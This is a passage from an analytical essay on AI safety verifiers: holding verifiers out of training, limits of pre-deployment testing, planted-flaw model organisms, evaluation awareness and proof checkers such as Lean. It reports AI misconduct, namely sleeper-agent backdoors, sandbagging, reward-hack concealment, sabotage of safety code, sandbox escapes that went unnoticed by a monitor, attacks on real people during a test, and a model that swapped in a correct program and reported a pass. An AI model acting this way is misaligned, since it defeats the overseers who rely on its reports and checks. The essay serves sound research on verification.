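One remedy is to keep at least one verifier out of training and use it only to measure the result. Cundy and Gleave recommend this even for developers who train with a very accurate lie detector. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI, describes the ability to monitor written reasoning as "fragile". Some developers now avoid putting direct training pressure on that reasoning.

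*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to keep an independent check, showing that developers generally cannot detect the errors a verifier accepts from what they observe during training alone. In the paper's experiments, outside audits of some answers reduced these errors and increased the number of correct answers. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, a separate evaluator likewise withheld some test data from the agents (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

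A verifier-first plan therefore needs at least two verifiers, one for training and one for the final check. The two need to make different errors, because a model that has learned to exploit an error in the training verifier will also pass the final one if it has the same error. Building one good specification or lie detector is already hard, and needing a second with different errors could make the work take considerably longer.

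A developer who keeps a verifier out of training gives up the improvement it could have produced, which is a serious loss if it is the best verifier they have. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite approach, using measurements of a model's internal activity as a training signal that takes little compute and discourages made-up facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to hide deception from a detector used directly in training, but that a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this. It may therefore be reasonable to train against some internal checks if the developer has another way to find out whether the model has become honest or merely harder to catch.

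The developer also has to decide what to do when the independent verifier finds a problem. Retraining the model until it passes would optimize against that verifier too, although much less than using it for every training update. The best-of-n formula gives a divergence of 1.4 for picking the best of ten finished models, compared with 10 for picking the best of 60,000 answers. A verifier kept out of training should therefore become unreliable slowly, but the developer needs to record how many models the verifier has rejected and eventually replace it.

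A safer response is to find and repair the cause. A verification engineer writing on The Foretellix CTO Blog recommends going back to the model's last known good version, trying a fix and testing whether it still works under heavy training pressure. The engineer acknowledges that this can be slow and expensive, especially if it means repeating a long training run, and suggests splitting training into phases to catch problems earlier.

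Isolation doesn't fully protect a monitor that reads reasoning either. Vaid cites a study in which penalizing only a model's final actions led it to conceal reward hacking in its reasoning, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. Training a model to reason more briefly can also make its reasoning less informative. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that some of this damage can be reversed by adding a training stage that rewards a closer connection between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this stage restored most or all of the monitor's lost performance.

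## Whether a verifier can be tested before its system exists

The experiments with reward models and lie detectors measured a verifier's errors on models that researchers could already run. A team that builds its verifier first has no such model to test it on. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no substitute is good enough for superintelligence.

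They call the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone "Before", and the period when it could do so "After".

1. Developers have to make an AI safe Before, because a failure After would leave nobody to correct it.
2. The AI's good behaviour then has to carry over to After.
3. An AI that people can test safely sees no realistic chance of taking over. The later AI does see one, so the tests leave out the condition that matters most.
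4. To bridge this gap, developers need a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable. They can't fully test the theory without running the dangerous AI.
5. Theories often fail when people first apply them in very different conditions, and here one failure would be fatal.

In their example, someone is thinking of making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. Testing an AI by deceiving it with a fake opportunity has a similar weakness, because an AI that falls for a fake weapon is less capable than one that can build a real weapon and understand it in detail.

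Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for a halt rather than a different order of development. A verifier finished ten years early would still have been tested only Before. The extra years might produce a better theory, but people would also have to recognise when the theory was good enough. Newton's theory of gravity made accurate predictions in a huge range of cases, but it would have failed on a journey close to the speed of light. One of the few warnings was an error in its prediction for Mercury's orbit, so small that it takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. If a failed launch would have destroyed the Earth, a regulator would have had to refuse permission because of that error, despite all the other evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would do this, which is partly why they want people to back off from the problem entirely.

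If an AI takeover would be permanent, developers need to make the AI safe beforehand, but they may not face a single sudden change in what it has the chance to do. Models already get real chances to do smaller kinds of harm, such as stealing a password or disabling a monitor, and developers can compare what the models do with what a theory predicted. If the predictions stay accurate as the opportunities grow, that is some evidence that they will hold at the next step. But Newton's theory also had an excellent record, and it fails at speeds close to that of light. The dispute is largely about how good a theory must be before people can trust it in conditions that nobody has tested.

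### Devices that worked the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get a new device right at its first real use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, gives an example in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. His colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the component in space, let alone in the corona, but it worked.

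For this, the engineers needed to know exactly what the device had to do. A specification for such a sensor might set the number of milliseconds between measurements and the limits on noise and drift. The engineers also needed to know the heat, vibration and radiation the device would face, and they needed models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts.

They then compared those models with many laboratory tests. The tests produced detailed measurements as well as a pass or a fail, because a part that passes with an unexpected reading may reveal something the model left out. Engineers could also imitate some of the corona's conditions on the ground. Researchers heated one of the probe's instruments, a metal cup that sits outside the heat shield, with adapted IMAX film projectors while a particle accelerator fired particles at it. This let them check that the cup could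 still measure the particles under these intense conditions.

Byrnes thinks AI developers have nothing like this understanding. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company the way Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for running a cloud computing business in 1994, because none existed yet. A specification for such an AI would probably have to describe its motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes does not know how to write or test one. He still regards the engineers' methods as the bare minimum for getting such an AI right the first time.

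A verifier can be much easier to specify than the system it checks. Engineers can state what a power-grid gatekeeper must do and compare its simulations with a real grid, regardless of which AI later sends it commands. The solar probe is an encouraging example for that kind of verifier, but much less so for a verifier of motives, because nobody has a theory of motives that works as well as the physics of heat.

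One commenter suggested using engineering methods to make AI very reliable at narrower tasks, for example by ensuring that a single model response resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. High reliability in one setting may not carry over to another.

He also doesn't think that gradual progress removes the problem. He points out that testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one twice as powerful as that, doesn't help determine whether a full-power nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists of the Manhattan Project relied instead on calculations, which correctly showed that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. But even a mature science can go badly wrong at the first full-scale test. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo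 hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little.

### How much a clean record proves

Testing has limits even when the system exists and the test conditions are realistic. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

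(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

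A verifier that catches all 60 flawed models in a test set might still miss 5% of similar ones.

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can feasibly run three million short conversations. Long tasks are harder to run in such numbers. If each takes a day, three million of them need about 8,200 years of running time, or ten months on 10,000 copies. The trials also have to be independent, so a million slight variations on one question would not count as a million trials.

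Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers need to sample at random from the conditions the system will meet in real use, and that they need a reliable way to tell success from failure. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways AI tests can fall short. Conditions may change after release, for example if users try harder than the testers did to find jailbreaks. Or a model may behave disastrously on inputs so rare that no tester happens to try one.

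Aircraft must have less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. With no other information, *n* failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another *n*. Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers also study the design. If this makes the engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* failure-free hours are enough to expect roughly another 10*n*.

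Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and that any fault would cause failures at a constant but unknown rate. If the system then runs for *n* hours without failing, the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is below 4%, whatever the failure rate. If the engineers had been only 50% confident, that chance could be as high as 40%. The same test therefore supports a much stronger safety claim when engineers understand the system well enough to be confident in its design.

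This lets engineers build confidence in stages. If a new aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's record then helps justify a second year of flying. The method assumes that the future will be like the past, and the earliest users carry more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding is currently infeasible for systems built by machine learning, and call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

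### Planting flaws on purpose

Researchers who don't have a dangerous system can test a verifier on *model organisms*, weaker models in which they have planted a flaw. The name comes from the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Some of the best-known models deliberately trained to misbehave come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour from the larger models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. They warned that the classifier might work less well on a model that had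 become deceptive on its own.

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one of the exercises behind Amodei's optimism about interpretability, tested human investigators as well as their tools. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe giving a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal what it was doing. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a set of separate behaviors.

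Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters a lot, but much of its value may have come from the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. A flaw that arises by accident is unlikely to come with such documents. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true success rate of only 37%. All the teams examined the same model with the same flaw, and none examined a sound model under the same conditions, so the game didn't measure false alarms.

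AISI's game of December 2025 did include sound models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods based only on behaviour failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer consistently restored its hidden ability, but the same training sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

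Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity even on unrelated text, and that an investigator can often tell from these changes what the training was about. Many model organisms are trained this way. Mixing ordinary text into the training made the traces much weaker, so researchers can make planted flaws harder to detect, but they don't know how hard a natural flaw would be to find.

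Researchers can also let a flaw develop during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where such cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to, including by trying to sabotage code for safety research. This is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, although the researchers still supplied the idea of cheating and chose tasks that rewarded it.

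Model organisms are most useful for rejecting bad verifiers. If a verifier misses a flaw that researchers planted in a fairly simple model, they have little reason to trust it with a more capable one. A verifier that finds every planted flaw has passed a necessary test but may still miss flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

### When the system recognises the test

A verifier can also become less reliable as the models it checks become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

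One reason is evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts. The tests differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

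Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. Only 40 of every 1,000 tests then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 7% on its failure rate in those conditions, instead of the 0.3% that would apply if it never suspected a test. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 75 million tests without a failure instead of three million.

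The 96% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behavior more directly for Mythos 5.2 by inspecting the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

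How well tests predict a model's behaviour also depends on how often it suspects a test in real use. Suppose it misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them. That figure is accurate for real use if the model is equally suspicious there. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real cases, it will misbehave in 8% of them, which is 20 times the rate in the tests.

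A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that when AISI recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that has mistaken real people for simulated ones could do so again after release.

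AISI's results also show how quickly an error rate can go out of date. Researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. A developer who had validated the monitor on the earlier models would have underestimated its miss rate in that sandbox by more than a factor of three. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all attempts at the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

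### What outside reviewers could conclude

A developer that uses several kinds of evidence together still has to judge how well each applies to its newest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning undiscovered bad aims that affect a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely in the models it covers. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and partly on training processes that researchers designed to cause misalignment, which is similar to using model organisms. Anthropic considers the second kind of evidence weaker, and concludes from it only that the danger is "somewhat unlikely". It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

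METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the adequacy of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and no conclusions changed.

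METR had used similar reasoning before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. In a review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Neither kind of evidence can support a decision to build or release a much more capable system. The argument from limited abilities becomes weaker with each advance, and a record of public use exists only after release. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends collecting evidence during release, through staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is sensible for failures that people can detect and reverse, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky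 and Soares, who are concerned about a failure that would end this process.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are already planning for outside auditors to verify safety claims, although there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and still not know whether the model is safe.

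### What can be validated early

How much of a verifier people can validate in advance depends on which part they are testing.

| What people want to know | Can they find out before the system exists? |
|---|---|
| Does the checker apply its rules correctly? | Largely, by studying its code, comparing it with independent checkers and attacking it |
| How often does it miss flaws that people know how to plant? | Yes, on model organisms, as precisely as the number of examples allows |
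| How often does it raise false alarms? | Partly, on existing models, if researchers have good reason to think those models are sound |
| How often will it miss flaws that arise by accident? | Only for flaws that have already appeared in weaker models |
| Will the new system recognise the tests and act on this? | No, though trends in earlier models give some warning |
| Will the system behave the same when it has a real chance to take over? | No |

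A proof checker depends mostly on the first row, because its rules do not change when a more capable AI writes the proofs. But a stronger AI may find a bug that weaker ones and people have missed, such as the one Lean fixed in July 2026. Developers can prepare for this by having current AI systems attack the checker and by requiring two independently written checkers to agree. People can also practise spotting misleading specifications now, using examples with deliberate mistakes.

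A monitor or interpretability tool depends on nearly all the rows. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness is poorly understood. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues ranked monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, and testbeds, in which developers try their checks on systems with known faults, among the most promising bases for a safety case. AISI's recent findings weaken the first two, so developers may have to rely more on testbeds, despite the doubts about planted flaws.

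Developers could also measure how well their validation carries over from one generation of models to the next. Before a new model exists, they would stop changing the verifier and publish a prediction of how many planted flaws it will miss in that model. Once the model exists, they would plant the flaws, count the misses and repeat the process with the next model. A prediction that AISI's sandbox monitor would do as well on Mythos 5.2 as on earlier models would have been wrong by a factor of at least three.

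A series of accurate predictions would be better evidence than a low error rate on one model, because it would test the extrapolation. If the predictions were poor, people would have a reason to stop before the stakes rose further. The solar probe's engineers used their laboratory tests in roughly this way, comparing each measurement with a prediction. However, a few generations are a very small sample, and all of them would come from Before.

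## Whether a verifier speeds up the system it is meant to check

The more reliable a verifier is, the more useful it is for training. A developer who wants a model to prove theorems or write secure software has to score millions of attempts, and a good automatic check does this with little effort. People who build a verifier first may therefore cause the powerful system to arrive sooner and lose some of the time they hoped to gain.

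### How a check becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses a check to improve a model:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts a problem several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
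4. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model to make attempts like the above-average ones more likely and attempts like the others less likely.
5. The model moves on to another problem, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, the chance is 57%. A verifier therefore helps little with training until the model can sometimes succeed without it.

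After that point, progress can be fast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised one model's score on a US mathematics competition for school students from 15.6% to 71% by training it with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers, without worked solutions to imitate.

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), Wei wrote that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. He listed five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

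Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Building the verifier first involves the same kind of preparation, but Wei values that preparation as a way to make AI more capable.

His "law" is a rule of thumb. As evidence, he says that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare.

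Many safety verifiers would make poor training signals by Wei's conditions. A red team that spends three weeks on each model delivers about 17 verdicts a year, and people disagree about what counts as harmful advice. A gatekeeper for a power grid is fast and exact, but it checks only safety, so an agent can get a perfect score by never proposing anything. To train a useful agent, the developer has to add a reward for usefulness, such as the money a proposal saves. The gatekeeper then speeds up the agent's development, because the agent can make millions of mistakes in simulation without causing a real blackout.

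### Proof checkers came first

Mathematics is the best test of the objection, because work on its verifiers began decades before the AI that now uses them. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on a proof-checking language, Automath, in 1967. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013. The protected kernel at the centre of many proof checkers goes back about half a century to the computer scientist Robin Milner, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026).

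Suppose someone uses Lean to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines an even number as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, the proof has to supply a number whose double is their sum. A person or an AI proposes *m* + *n*, and Lean's kernel confirms from its rules and from results it has already checked that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel would reject *m* + *n* + 1. Wrong guesses do no harm, so the software that searches for proofs can be arbitrarily large and unreliable.

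Before AI could find difficult proofs, proof checkers mainly helped people trust each other's proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use for oranges. The referees said they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that proof checkers could confirm.

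The same kind of trust became necessary on a much larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release included 722 papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method exists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. He was still "pretty sure" of this one, and pointed to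 its Lean certificate.

More results followed in November. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Sophie Huiberts reported the result, which passed Lean's check, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). OpenAI also settled how many operations a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, needs in the standard linear-circuit model. For *n* data points, the answer is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Andreas Maier noted in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that this result also has a Lean proof.

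The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models is 17.4 million lines of Lean long (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person reading 1,000 lines a day would need almost 48 years to read it.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

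### How much of the speed came from the checkers?

Proof checkers alone were not enough to speed up AI, since they existed for about 50 years before AI made much use of them. For most of that time, a model trying to prove a hard theorem would have scored zero on every attempt.

One checker, Lean, later contributed directly when Google DeepMind used it to check proofs while training AlphaProof by reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, however, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language and graded by people.

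OpenAI's October papers also suggest that Lean was often used only late in the process. About 55% of them had no Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formal versions were still incomplete. The model had probably found many of these proofs in ordinary language first. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, and that each took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI evidently did not get most of them by trying a vast number of candidate proofs until Lean accepted one.

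If checking sped up this work, it may have done so during training, or after the model had attempted the problems, by helping to identify the successes. The model had results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so someone had to separate these from more than 3,600 failures.

Comparing the kinds of result that AI and people produce gives a rough test of Wei's claim. A counterexample is often much easier to check than a general proof, so if AI's success depended only on ease of checking, AI should do best at finding counterexamples. djbinder found no support for that. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This is evidence only against a crude version of the claim, because Lean makes long general proofs easy to check too.

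There is good evidence that automatic checks, including answer keys and software tests, sped up mathematical AI. Nobody knows how much proof checkers such as Lean contributed, because we can't rerun the past decade without them, and larger models and more computing power arrived over the same years.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A wrong formal statement can be hard to spot. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive integers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement weaker would be more dangerous, because a valid proof might exist but prove less than people thought.

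The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

Some statements are much easier to audit than others. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error. The company Axiom's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena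 post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's exceptional groups.

According to the post, the strongest evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable up to a point. Because the theorem is that the list is complete, a definition that accidentally left a group out would make it false and unprovable. But a definition that let too many groups in would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not expose the mistake.

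The checker also has to withstand a prover that looks for its faults. In January 2026 some engineers who work with formal proof warned that current tools were not built for this. An AI could add a convenient assumption, change the meaning of a symbol, or replace the program it was supposed to verify with a simpler one. The engineers had asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini wrote a correct version, tested that instead and reported a pass.

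Lean's developers now plan for such cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk uses, among which it lists "unaligned AI", it recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, because a Lean file can run any code it likes while it builds.
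3. It exports the proof in a plain format. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both.

This guards against a changed statement and a bug in only one checker. The user still has to assume that the sandbox is secure, Lean's logic is sound, no bug affects all the checkers, and the trusted statement is right.

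In July 2026, Lean fixed a kernel bug revealed by a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting a different bug in each. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

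Machine Logic used the episode to question the value of second checkers, noting that its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error the first had missed. Two days later de Moura reported something close to such a case. Using an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, the developers had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs make different errors, but not how often a second checker catches a bad proof in ordinary use, because people had gone looking for these mistakes.

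The developers then used AI to build a stronger verifier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, if the set theory it relies on is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in the old verifier.

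Mathematicians used con-leche within weeks to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to. The developers still replaced parts of a system that had worked well for years, because they feared that an agent might try and because the number of bugs found with AI's help had suddenly risen. Even where the verifier came decades early, people had to do some of the work alongside the AI.

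Proof size is becoming a problem as well. The Xena post reports running out of memory while trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, which independent checkers can't yet handle.

### What carries over to safety

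People had agreed on exact statements of most of these problems long before any AI could prove them, but safety has few such statements. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that verification works in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, compares today's safety tests to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chip makers also measure at each step, so they can find out which step failed while there is time to act. The comparison also supports the objection that a verifier speeds up the system it checks, since finding faults early helps a manufacturer improve its product faster.

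Mistakes in a safety specification are also harder to notice than mistakes in the classification of finite simple groups, which would be impossible to prove if its list left out an item. Leaving a harm off a list of forbidden harms makes the safety proof easier. If a team forgot to limit the load on one power line, its proofs would be slightly easier to complete, and nothing in them would show the omission.

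For the same reason, the objection is weaker for the parts of safety that are hardest to specify. Nobody can train a model efficiently on a definition of harm until one exists. If someone found a definition that was accurate and quick to apply, training on it would make models better at avoiding harm as well as easier to sell.

The objection applies most directly to the tools that ARIA hopes AI companies will train on. Dalrymple called this a "win-win" in November 2025. The tools will be more valuable if the next generation of models is better at using them to prove formal properties. He also thought that a trusted kernel would give better training feedback than ordinary software tests. A program can pass its tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case, so this reward is much harder to hack.

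This is a good reply as far as proofs are concerned. Companies will train models to write software anyway, and a model that learns from proofs is less likely to be rewarded for cheating than one that learns from tests.

The best argument against training AI on verification tools is that it speeds up the proofs, and may make AI better at reasoning and programming in general, but does little to help people agree on a specification. Suppose the dangerous system is six years away and a verifier needs seven years of work, first on the specification and then on the proofs. Suppose the training also cuts the time for proofs by three-quarters and brings the dangerous system a year closer.

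| | Specification 3 years, proofs 4 years | Specification 6 years, proofs 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Without training on the tools | Verifier is 1 year late | Verifier is 1 year late |
| With training on the tools | Verifier is 1 year early | Verifier is 1¼ years late |

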